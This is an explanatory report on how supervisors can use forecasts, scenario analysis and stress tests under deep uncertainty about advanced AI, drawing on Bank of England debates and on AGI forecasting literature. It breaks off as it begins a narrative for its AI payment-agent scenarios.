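# Scenario analysis and stress testing for supervisors facing deep uncertainty about advanced AI

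## Supervisors, advanced AI and deep uncertainty

Scenario analysis and stress testing are methods of preparing for futures that nobody can predict with confidence. In a scenario analysis, planners describe several possible futures and work out how their plans would fare in each. In a stress test, they specify a severe shock and check whether an institution would still meet a stated standard after it. Military planners and the oil company Shell developed scenario work in the decades after the Second World War, and bank supervisors made stress tests a routine part of their work after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Supervisors have since applied both methods to climate change. Advanced AI is a newer application. The term covers frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution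 did.

### What supervisors decide

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees institutions and can require them to act. Central banks and prudential regulators (those responsible for the soundness of individual firms) oversee banks and insurers. Securities regulators oversee markets. Newer authorities, such as the European Commission's AI Office, oversee the companies that develop AI models.

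Supervisors' powers differ from country to country but are broadly similar. A bank supervisor can set capital requirements, which make a bank fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. It can demand reports, and it can require controls such as a ceiling on lending to one borrower or a human check on automated credit decisions. It can also make a bank write and rehearse a contingency plan, such as one for keeping payments running if the main software supplier fails. AI regulators rely mostly on reports and controls, such as documentation, model evaluations and notices of serious incidents. Capital requirements have no established equivalent for AI developers.

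Many decisions about how to use these powers depend on how AI develops. Whether a loan to a data-centre builder is sound depends on whether demand for computing keeps growing. A bank that gives a young accountant a thirty-year mortgage is making an assumption about how well accountancy will pay over that time. If several banks run their fraud detection on one company's model, their supervisor has to decide how much fallback capacity to require. An AI regulator has to decide which capabilities should oblige a developer to tighten its security, before anyone knows in what order those capabilities will appear.

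Waiting is also a decision, because recruiting specialists, writing rules and building up capital take years. Acting early may entrench badly aimed measures, but acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term borrowed from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

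In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used *risk* for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from records (house fires). Champagne producers, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share does, so they enter the loss as a cost. A bank's credit card losses in an ordinary year come close to this kind of risk. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases in which people do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar instances.

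Whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000 is an example of uncertainty in Knight's sense. It comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whom *‘We simply do not know’* quotes in a discussion of regulators. A political scientist could probably be persuaded to name a probability, but Elster doubted that anyone would even contemplate acting on it.

*Deep uncertainty* goes further than Elster's example, in which everybody at least agrees on what the two outcomes are. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defined it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model that connects the driving forces to the outcomes, the probability distributions for the model's main variables, and the value to place on the outcomes. Climate change is the book's standard case.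 Analysts can put distributions on the sensitivity of the climate and on the damage from warming, but an unforeseen invention or a political upheaval could matter more than either. Governments also disagree about how much weight to give people who will live a century from now.

The distinction affects a supervisor's usual tools. Cost-benefit analysis, which many regulators must carry out before they issue a rule, multiplies each outcome by its probability. Cass Sunstein concedes in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the method becomes difficult, and perhaps impossible, when an agency knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Farber (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that possible catastrophes make this problem worse. Leaving them out can seriously skew the analysis, but an unprecedented event, such as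 runaway AI (one of Farber's examples), has no past frequency from which to estimate a probability.

Lempert and colleagues had horizons of 25 to 100 years in mind, whereas a bank stress test usually looks two to five years ahead. But their definition of deep uncertainty applies over any horizon when the parties lack an agreed model, agreed odds or agreed values, and a fast-moving technology can leave them in that position within a few years.

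### One question in four forms

Suppose a supervisor wants to know how AI could affect banks' losses on household loans. People ask this kind of question in at least four ways, and an answer to one version can't replace an answer to another.

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, usually with a date or a probability attached. For example, a forecast could give the probability that unemployment among office workers will pass 10 per cent by the end of 2029.

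A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of a possible future, not a prediction. For example, a scenario might assume that AI systems take over most routine office work within three years while jobs in care and construction keep growing. Supervisors would then work out who loses income, which loans go bad, and how banks and the government respond.

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one assumption in a model and holds the others fixed to measure how much the result changes. For example, it could estimate how much loan losses rise if unemployment among office workers is 8 per cent instead of 6.

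A *stress test* is a calculation or trial that checks whether an institution or system would stay above a stated standard under a specified severe shock. For example, a supervisor might test whether a bank's CET1 ratio (its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) would remain above the required minimum if unemployment among office workers reached 12 per cent and house prices fell by a quarter.

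Only the forecast includes an explicit claim about likelihood, but people who use 12 per cent rather than 40 in a stress test still have some idea of what is plausible.

### Why forecasts of advanced AI lie decades apart

Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which many authors take to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent account of these forecasts. Language models did most of the drafting, which human researchers directed and checked, and the researchers do not present it as a systematic review. It covers the arguments well but is less useful on current capabilities, since its figures date from early 2026.

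Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Metaculus (July 2026), which pools estimates from many forecasters, listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" among its questions on AGI. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

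These forecasts concern different events. Amodei spoke of performance in a set of intellectual fields. Metaculus needs criteria that a referee can check, and these set a lower bar than many common definitions. The Institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The effect of the definition is clearest within a single 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

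Even the definitions are disputed. The RAND review lists eight, from economic usefulness to the ability to automate AI research, and in it "high-level machine intelligence" can mean either outperforming humans at every task or doing most professions about as well as a typical person. The review also separates three events that forecasters treat as one: a capability exists (perhaps only inside the company that built it), it is deployed in widely used products, and it measurably affects the economy or security. The distinction matters because an AI regulator worried about models that can attack computer networks needs to know when the capability exists, while a bank supervisor worried about mortgages needs to know when employers start cutting jobs, which could be soon afterwards or many years later.

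Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three questions about how AI progress works.

One uncertainty is whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough. Performance has improved predictably as computing power has increased by several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no reason for this trend to stop. Sceptics answer that the systems lack causal reasoning and a model of the world, and that developers may run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032.

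Another uncertainty is how fast a capability spreads once it exists. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, but ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Economists who expect slow change reply that signing up for a product is very different from reorganising a firm around it. This dispute may be the hardest to resolve early, because both camps would expect to see fast adoption and little effect in the national statistics at this stage.

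The last is how quickly AI would improve after it reaches human level in important tasks. If AI systems can do most AI research, years of progress might take only months, and might happen inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress. Developers have the best evidence. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, the company used its own models to make the ratings.

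So the parties lack both an agreed model and agreed probabilities, because AGI has not arrived and nobody has a track record in predicting it. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, cited in the RAND review, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of laypeople. Models that derive a date from computing power do not settle the question, because a modest change in one biological assumption can move the date by decades. The OECD scenarios that Xavier describes range from a plateau to an acceleration by 2030. The OECD assigns them no probabilities because the evidence cannot rule any of them out.

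Better measurement might narrow the range, but models keep saturating the tests used to measure them. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which models remained well below experts. By September, its maintainer, Epoch AI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

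The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, has reached a similar limit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at the end of 2025. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR (May 2026) estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The growth rate is also uncertain. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but in "Time Horizon 1.1", METR (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 (it has since revised some of the underlying values downwards). A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is some 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. Reaching it would take ten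 months at the faster rate or almost two years at the slower one, and possibly less, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for the starting point.

A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh a security threat against a delayed product differently because their values differ. Strict early rules can also favour large incumbents over start-ups, a drawback that is hard to measure because nobody can count the products that were never made.

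Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and capital investment as robust signals, and specific arrival dates for advanced AI as weak ones. They also rate the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates as robust, because it appears across several independent methods. That last rating deserves some caution, since they note elsewhere that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make them err in the same direction.

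### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists would say that a supervisor should still use probabilities. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold without a record of similar cases and reveals in any decision they make. Suppose that a contingency plan costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if a certain AI shock, which has probability *p*, occurred. For a supervisor who simply compares average costs, the plan is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the plan costs 1 billion and would avert a loss of 20 billion, the threshold is 5 per cent. Even under deep uncertainty, a supervisor acts as if the probability were above 5 per cent by demanding the plan, or below it by not doing so.

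Knight himself gave the Bayesians some support. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If he must bet, he has to act as though the chances were equal. Knight thought that when a decision stands entirely alone, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person acts.

A Bayesian would represent ignorance with a wide probability distribution. A supervisor might spread probability over arrival dates for transformative AI from 2028 to 2100, reserve some for the possibility that it never arrives, and update the distribution as evidence comes in. An official who cannot give a single number can often give a range, which may be enough to settle the decision.

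Lempert and colleagues accept that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a choice when its assumptions hold, but they argue that those assumptions fail in cases like these. This is partly because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so even a distribution that looks wide may be too narrow. The decision also depends on how much weight the supervisor gives each group of experts. Suppose sceptical experts put the probability of the shock in the example at 2 per cent and worried ones put it at 20 per cent. If the supervisor gives the sceptics 80 per cent of the weight, the combined probability is 5.6 per cent and the supervisor demands the plan. If the sceptics get 90 per cent, it falls to 3.8 per cent and the supervisor does not demand it. No record of past forecasts can settle those weights, which is one reason some analysts prefer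 decision rules that don't use probabilities. A Bayesian would reply that the supervisor is weighting the experts implicitly even then, and that writing the weights down at least lets other people dispute them.

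## Choosing between a forecast, a scenario analysis and a stress test

A supervisor can choose a method without settling the argument about probabilities, because many supervisory questions do not depend on how likely an event is. Five questions cover most cases.

A forecast is useful when a decision depends on how likely something is. For example, a supervisor may be deciding whether to recruit specialists in AI payment agents now or in three years. Even a rough probability that large banks will use such agents by 2028 would help with that decision.

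The question "What could happen?" calls for scenario analysis. Supervisors face it when nobody has worked out how a development would affect the institutions they supervise. For example, if AI systems start to do the work of a bank's corporate customers, some of those customers might become more profitable and others might close.

A stress test suits the question "Would we survive this?", but only once somebody has described "this" in enough detail to calculate the damage or rehearse the response.

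Two methods address the question *What would make us fail?* In a reverse stress test, a firm assumes that it has failed and works back to the causes. In large-scale model exploration, analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common.

When the damage depends on how other people react, as in a bank run, supervisors can use a tabletop exercise. Participants play banks, ministers or technology companies and respond to each other's decisions.

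Institutions tend to reach for the method they already have. A central bank with an annual stress test can easily turn every new worry into another stress scenario, and so ask whether banks would survive a shock before anyone understands what the shock would do to borrowers. The methods differ both in what they need and in what they can support:

| Method | Inputs | Output | Usable horizon | Needs probabilities? | Decision it can justify | Typical failure |
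|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A question with a date and checkable criteria; past frequencies or practised forecasters | A probability or a range | Months to a few years; beyond that, very wide ranges | Yes: they are the output | When to act, and whether a measure is worth its cost | False precision, or a forecast of the wrong event |
| Scenario analysis | Driving forces, expert judgement, a few consistent stories | Several futures, and how plans fare in each | Years to decades | No | Contingency plans, data collection, the choice of what to test | Readers take one story for a prediction, or all the stories resemble the present |
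| Stress test | A severe shock in figures, data on each firm, a loss model or a recovery standard | A capital ratio or recovery time to compare with the standard | Two to five years for capital; hours to weeks for operations | No, but somebody must judge what is plausible | A capital requirement, or an order to repair a weakness | The real shock takes another path, or the loss model breaks down |
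| Reverse stress test | A definition of failure; knowledge of how the firm makes money | Conditions that would break the firm | Same as the stress test | Not for the search, only for ranking what it finds | Limits on a concentration; a change of business model | Firms pick disasters so extreme that nobody acts on them |
| Tabletop exercise | Players with real experience, a storyline, referees | Decisions that people made, and gaps in powers or communication | Usually hours to months of simulated time | No | Who decides what in a crisis; rehearsal of plans | The outcome depends on who was in the room |
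| Large-scale model exploration | A computer model and a range for each assumption | Combinations of assumptions under which a plan fails | As long as the model's structure holds, sometimes decades | No; analysts can add them afterwards | A choice between plans; which assumptions to monitor | Every run shares the model's blind spots |

Capital stress tests have short horizons because banks change. Over ten years a bank replaces much of its lending and may leave whole lines of business, so a calculation that holds today's balance sheet fixed for that long will not match the bank's actual business by the end.

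### The price of a comparable number

Suppose a supervisor wants two banks, each with a CET1 ratio of 14 per cent, to stay above 7 per cent in a severe recession. In a stress test, Bank A falls to 9.5 per cent and Bank B to 6.5 per cent. The supervisor can rank them and order Bank B to raise more capital. If Bank B objects, the supervisor can reply that both banks faced the same shock and the same standard.

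That order is only as reliable as the scenario and the loss model behind it. Bank A passed because the model put its fall at 4.5 percentage points. If the true fall were two-thirds larger, at 7.5 points, A would end at 6.5 per cent and fail as well. Supervisors can check a recession model against decades of defaults, but they have no comparable records of what happens to mortgages after AI displaces large numbers of well-paid staff.

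Now suppose the supervisor examines three futures instead of one. If AI is slow to spread, both banks stay at 12 per cent. If an AI boom ends in a crash, A falls to 6 per cent and B to 8. If automation is rapid, A falls to 8 and B to 6. The supervisor learns that the two banks are vulnerable to opposite outcomes, which the single recession could not show. But A is weaker in the crash and B is weaker under rapid automation, so nobody can rank them without deciding how much weight each future deserves.

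The supervisor could require each bank to survive the worst of its own scenarios, but the resulting number would depend on how harsh the scenario writers happened to be. The severity of an ordinary stress test is also a matter of judgement, but supervisors can base it on past recessions and set it in advance for every bank, which makes it easier to defend.

Scenario analysis can still support a decision when the same action makes sense in every scenario. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, considered three ways frontier AI could change cyber risk (*Financial Stability Report*, July 2026). The scenarios differed in how fast the models improve at attacking software, how soon criminals get hold of them, and how quickly firms learn to repair weaknesses. In the best case, defenders stay ahead.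 In the middle case, large firms cope, but failures at shared suppliers disrupt several of them at once. In the worst case, the backlog of known, unrepaired weaknesses rises sharply and a system-wide incident becomes more likely.

The FPC attached no probabilities to these three cases, but it concluded that in all of them firms will have to patch their software much more often and much faster, and that the haste will itself cause errors and outages. A supervisor can act on that by telling banks to speed up their patching and test the patches properly. The cases do not show how many hours a particular bank should have to restore its payments after an attack, so a supervisor needs a stress test with a stated standard for that.

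### The dispute in Britain

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, and the Bank of England have argued over this choice since January 2026. The Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the Committee thought regulators were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

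The Bank already had a map of the risks. In April 2025 the FPC had named four areas in which the use of AI could threaten financial stability:

- **Core financial decisions of banks and insurers.** If many lenders rely on similar models, for instance, they may misjudge the same borrowers.
- **Financial markets.** Trading systems that respond to news in the same way could all sell at once.
- **AI service providers.** An outage at one company could interrupt services at many banks.
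- **The external cyber threat.** Attackers can use AI too, whether or not the banks do.

All four concern AI inside the financial system or AI that attackers use against it. A collapse in the share prices of AI companies, or mass unemployment among office workers, could hurt even banks that have never bought an AI product. The Bank began to examine AI share prices separately in October 2025.

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, answered the Committee on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" description but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, especially given the uncertainty about how AI will develop. She did not promise a dedicated test, but said the Bank would use scenario analysis to identify a range of plausible outcomes for the economy and financial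 markets, then ensure its existing stress tests covered that range. It would also add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and study with foreign counterparts whether AI trading agents might herd.

*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, as pleased that the Bank was tackling the problem "to some extent". She was more critical of the Treasury, which had not yet used its power to bring large AI and cloud companies under the financial regulators' oversight.

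Part of the disagreement comes from the term "stress test". The Bank of England's *Stress testing* lists three kinds: tests of whether banks, insurers and clearing houses could bear financial losses, system-wide exercises on how a shock spreads, and tests of operational disruption such as a cyber-attack. The Committee did not specify in its recommendation which kind it wanted or what a firm would have to do to pass.

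### A dedicated test or a wider general one

Supporters of a dedicated test can point out that AI may cause damage in ways that an ordinary recession scenario leaves out. A bank capital test typically tracks unemployment, house prices and interest rates quarter by quarter, so it could miss a wave of selling by automated traders that lasts only an afternoon.

A dedicated test would also force firms to find out what they own. AI companies now borrow through public bonds, private credit funds and special-purpose vehicles, and the Bank of England warned in July that lenders may struggle to see their full exposure. Many managers also do not fully understand the models they use. In evidence to the Committee, published by UK Parliament, Tom Mutton cited a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which only 34 per cent of management felt that they did. A test with a deadline gives firms a reason to fill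 these gaps. If the Bank publishes the results, Parliament can also check them, which it cannot easily do with scenario work that stays inside the central bank.

Stress tests can also be slow, which makes the evidence dilemma worse. The Bank's current system-wide exercise, on private markets, will not conclude until 2027, and worries about AI have widened since it began, according to the Bloomberg story *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026). In April 2026 the FPC judged that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but that the risks could rise quickly.

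The first argument for including AI in general stress tests is that capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. The Bank of England applied this reasoning in July, when its staff considered a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profitability and American share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay on their bonds, compared with safe debt, rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, of which about 1.1 come from more expensive corporate credit and 0.8 from the fall in shares. The staff then compared these effects with the scenarios in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 bank stress tests. Both scenarios were severe enough to cover the effects, and the banks had come through both tests.

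An AI-only test may also understate the danger, because it could miss the combinations of shocks that most worry supervisors. In July the FPC was particularly concerned that several weaknesses, including high share prices, leveraged hedge funds and heavy government borrowing, could cause trouble at the same time. A general scenario can combine a fall in AI shares with an energy shock.

Opponents of a dedicated test can add that there is little to measure yet for some AI risks. Trading firms use the more autonomous systems mostly for research, coding and surveillance, so an estimate of losses from fully autonomous trading would be largely guesswork. A test based on such an estimate could do harm if banks or ministers took a pass to mean that the financial system was safe from AI.

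The dispute is about whether an AI shock would reach banks through channels that existing scenarios already include. For a fall in share prices, the July exercise is good evidence that it mostly would. But the Committee had asked about market shocks set off by automated systems, and a calculation that starts with a 45 per cent fall in share prices cannot show whether AI traders would cause or deepen such a fall. The staff exercise also assumed that the markets for American and British government debt would keep working normally, and the Bank acknowledged that trouble there could have made the consequences more serious.

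So the Bank's argument is stronger on capital, and the Committee's is stronger on market behaviour and operations. The Bank's later plans fit that division. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported in November that the Bank would include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. In October, people told Bloomberg that AI was also an option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not made a decision. The Bank has not announced a separate AI test of bank capital.

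### Matching the tool to three supervisory questions

**Could banks absorb a collapse in AI valuations?** A stress test suits this question. Supervisors can quantify the shock, past crashes provide some evidence of how falling share prices and more expensive credit affect borrowers, and the losses would arrive within a few years. Supervisors can also judge the results against the minimum CET1 ratio and impose requirements on banks that do badly.

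The July exercise is a useful start, but it compared effects on the whole economy, and two banks facing the same recession can have very different amounts of money in data centres. A fuller test would apply the AI scenario to each bank and add the losses on its own loans to AI companies, their suppliers and the funds that finance them. Once those loans have been identified, the calculation from shock to capital ratio is the same as for any other recession.

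Supervisors would also have to repeat it often, because a reassuring result may not hold once AI companies have borrowed more. The FPC thought that these companies' modest debt had so far contained the risk, but the debt is growing fast. The five largest builders of AI data centres accounted for 3 per cent of outstanding high-grade American corporate bonds at the end of 2025 and for more than 15 per cent of new issues in the first months of 2026. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that by November the five companies were on course to issue over $305 billion of debt in the year.

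If an AI provider that many banks share stops working, the right measure is how long services are disrupted. A capital ratio is nearly useless here, because a bank could lose the system that screens its payments for fraud, leave customers unable to pay their rent for three days, and still report almost the same capital as before. British rules already require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption that could occur before the harm became intolerable. An operational stress test can check whether each bank would restore its service within that limit.

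The supervisor does not need a forecast to justify the effort, because failures at suppliers are common. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) reports European Central Bank data showing that about a fifth of major incidents at banks from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 originated with outside providers. The figure covers technology providers in general, so it does not indicate how often AI services fail.

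The supervisor needs a map of who depends on whom, including banks that use the AI company only through another firm's software. Even with that map, testing the banks one at a time is not enough. If ten banks all plan to switch to the same second provider, each plan might work alone, but together they may overwhelm that provider. A tabletop exercise with the banks, both providers and the authorities could expose that problem and show who has the power to decide which services come back first. The findings could justify an order to hold more fallback capacity, or support the case for bringing the provider under direct oversight.

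Scenario analysis is the better tool for examining how rapid automation of office work would affect household lending. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank planned to examine an AI shock and then decide whether to include the resulting loan defaults in its bank stress tests. That order is sensible because the same number of job losses could affect borrowers very differently. Losing one office job in eight over two years, with no new work to replace it, could leave many borrowers unable to repay their loans. Over ten years, the same loss might happen largely through retirement and retraining. Government support or a boom in other occupations could change either outcome.

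A supervisor who based a capital requirement on the first version would struggle to defend it. Any bank could hire an economist to write an equally consistent story in which its borrowers kept their incomes, and the supervisor would have no record of defaults to help choose between them. But the scenarios could justify less burdensome steps immediately. Many lenders record a borrower's income when they grant a mortgage but do not track the borrower's occupation afterwards. If losses in several scenarios are concentrated among, say, young accountants and software developers with large mortgages, the supervisor can require banks to keep that information up to date. Once the first large layoffs have produced data on missed payments, the supervisor can turn the most worrying scenario into a stress test.

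## Building a set of scenarios for advanced AI

Before a supervisor can turn a scenario into a stress test, somebody has to write the scenario and justify choosing it over the many other possible ones. Most methods for building a set follow roughly the same steps:

1. Fix the decision that the scenarios should inform, and the year they run to.
2. List the factors that could change the outcome.
3. Separate the nearly certain factors from the uncertain ones.
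4. Choose the most important uncertain factors as axes, and define both ends of each.
5. Combine the positions on the axes.
6. Remove combinations that contradict themselves.
7. Write a narrative for each combination worth keeping.
8. Name indicators that would show which narrative was coming true.

### Decision, factors and axes

Suppose a bank supervisor must decide how freely banks may let AI agents make payments, and how much fallback capacity banks should hold in case an AI provider fails. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one.) New rules would take about two years to write and introduce, and the supervisor wants them to last at least two more, so the scenarios run to the end of 2030.

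Specifying the decision first keeps the list of factors short. The number of AI providers matters here because it determines whether a bank can switch when one fails. A supervisor studying mortgages would care more about which occupations lose work.

Supervisors can use the six factors in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government's foresight team wrote for policymakers in all departments. The factors are how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

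Factors judged nearly certain go into every scenario, so a mistake about one affects the whole set. The Office lists several developments that recur in most or all of its futures, including rising capabilities and a few companies dominating the frontier market. Neither is safe to treat as certain. In one of the Office's scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the OECD scenarios that Xavier describes, includes a scenario in which capabilities stall at roughly the level of late 2025. The bank supervisor can more safely assume that criminals will use AI against banks and that banks will keep buying software from outside firms.

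The supervisor picks the few uncertain factors that would change the decision most, treats each as an axis, and describes what each end would look like in 2030. The Office writes a description of each end and uses a scale from 1 to 5 between them. The ends are the limits of what it considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

### Three ways to combine the factors

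The two-by-two matrix is the simplest method. Former Shell planners popularised it as consultants in the 1980s and 1990s. Planners choose the two factors that matter most, draw them as crossing lines, and write one story for each of the four corners. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for instance, crosses the advance of AI with the development of talent to describe four possible job markets in 2030. A board can remember four stories and discuss them in an afternoon, but every other factor has to stay in the background. A matrix of AI progress and workers' skills would not help the bank supervisor much, because neither factor shows how many banks depend on the same provider.

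Morphological analysis allows more factors. Analysts list the possible positions on every axis, then check whether each pair of positions from different axes could both be true at once. With *n* axes and *k* positions on each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations but only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*² pairs. Six axes with five positions each give 15,625 combinations, too many to review individually, but only 375 pairs. When analysts find an impossible pair, they can rule out every combination that contains it.

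The Office used this method, together with expert workshops, for its first set of scenarios in 2023. Five axes with two ends each gave 32 combinations, so ruling out a single pair of ends would have removed eight. The pairwise tests left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Pairwise tests cannot catch a contradiction that appears only when three things are true together, and the final vote reintroduces the experts' preferences.

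A third method needs no vote because it samples every combination. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) fix three axes in advance, each with two positions, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations within each class of threat. They want to avoid repeating the experience of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. Fixing the axes first makes it harder to fill a set with whatever worries people most at the time. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Somebody still chooses the axes, and when several scenarios fit one combination, they take the most severe. The number of scenarios also doubles with every added axis.

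The choice of method depends mostly on how much work each scenario will require. A two-by-two matrix suits a discussion among senior people with little time. Sampling every combination makes sense when a team needs only a paragraph per scenario and wants to find gaps in its preparations. Morphological analysis falls between these and suits a set that many departments will share, because it leaves a record of why the analysts dropped each combination.

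### Eight scenarios for AI agents in payments

The bank supervisor could choose three axes and define them as follows.

Progress is *fast* if, by the end of 2030, AI systems can complete digital projects that take a skilled person a month in at least half of their attempts. Otherwise it is *slow*. Providers are *few* if models from three or fewer companies do most of the AI work in banks. Agents are *reliable* if they make serious payment errors no more often than trained staff, even when someone is trying to deceive them.

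| Progress | Providers | Agents | What the supervisor would see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Few | Reliable | Banks hand most routine work to two or three companies and let the staff go | Keep |
| Fast | Few | Unreliable | Many banks depend on the same capable agents, which make the same mistakes | Doubtful, but keep |
| Fast | Many | Reliable | Good agents are cheap, and a bank can change supplier in a week | Doubtful, but keep |
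| Fast | Many | Unreliable | Powerful models circulate freely, and criminals adapt them | Hold in reserve |
| Slow | Few | Reliable | Modest, dependable tools come bundled with large cloud contracts | Doubtful, but keep |
| Slow | Few | Unreliable | Banks stay with a few suppliers whose products disappoint them | Strike out |
| Slow | Many | Reliable | AI becomes ordinary office software | Hold in reserve |
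| Slow | Many | Unreliable | Banks use a patchwork of cheap models that need constant checking | Keep |

Under the definition above, a scenario can combine fast progress with unreliable agents, because an agent can succeed at a month-long project half of the time and still send money to the wrong account in some of its failures. If "fast" meant that AI could do a month's work without supervision, progress would include reliability, and the supervisor's definition would exclude the most dangerous combinations. The Office's scenario Take-Off also combines the top score for capability with the bottom score for security.

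No scenario in the 2026 set combines fast progress with many providers. The Office's experts found that combination coherent in 2023, when a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI had the highest scores for both capability and access. The high cost of training the most advanced models makes the combination doubtful, and in the Office's Transformation Economy scenario only two American companies can still afford to train them. But a bank that wants an agent to process invoices may not need the best model, and it could choose among many that are a year behind.

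Slow progress with few providers is doubtful for the opposite reason, since rivals can catch up when the leaders slow down. Long contracts and the cost of connecting a new model to a bank's systems could still keep the market concentrated, provided that the products work. If they do not, the leading companies have neither a technical advantage nor satisfied customers, so the supervisor drops the combination of slow progress, few providers and unreliable agents. A critic could object that banks rarely replace even bad software, but little is lost because other scenarios cover both dependence on a few companies and unreliable agents. Recording the reason for dropping the combination lets a later team restore it.

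Seven narratives are too many for most purposes. Four of the eight combinations can cover every pair of conditions, such as few providers and reliable agents, exactly once. These are fast progress with few providers and unreliable agents; fast progress with many providers and reliable agents; slow progress with few providers and reliable agents; and slow progress with many providers and unreliable agents. The supervisor should add a fifth, fast progress with few providers and reliable agents, because that is where banks would depend on AI most heavily.

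Supervisors can already draw some conclusions about the rules from these five scenarios. If progress is slow, staff can process payments by hand during an outage. If it is fast and agents are reliable, outages may be rare, but the staff who knew how to do this will have left, so the fallback has to be a second system or a team the bank keeps for the purpose. If agents are unreliable, a limit on payment size helps more than a spare provider. A map of which banks depend on which provider is useful in every scenario.

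### Narratives and indicators

A narrative has to explain how the world gets from today to the end point. This is a short one for fast progress, few providers and unreliable agents:

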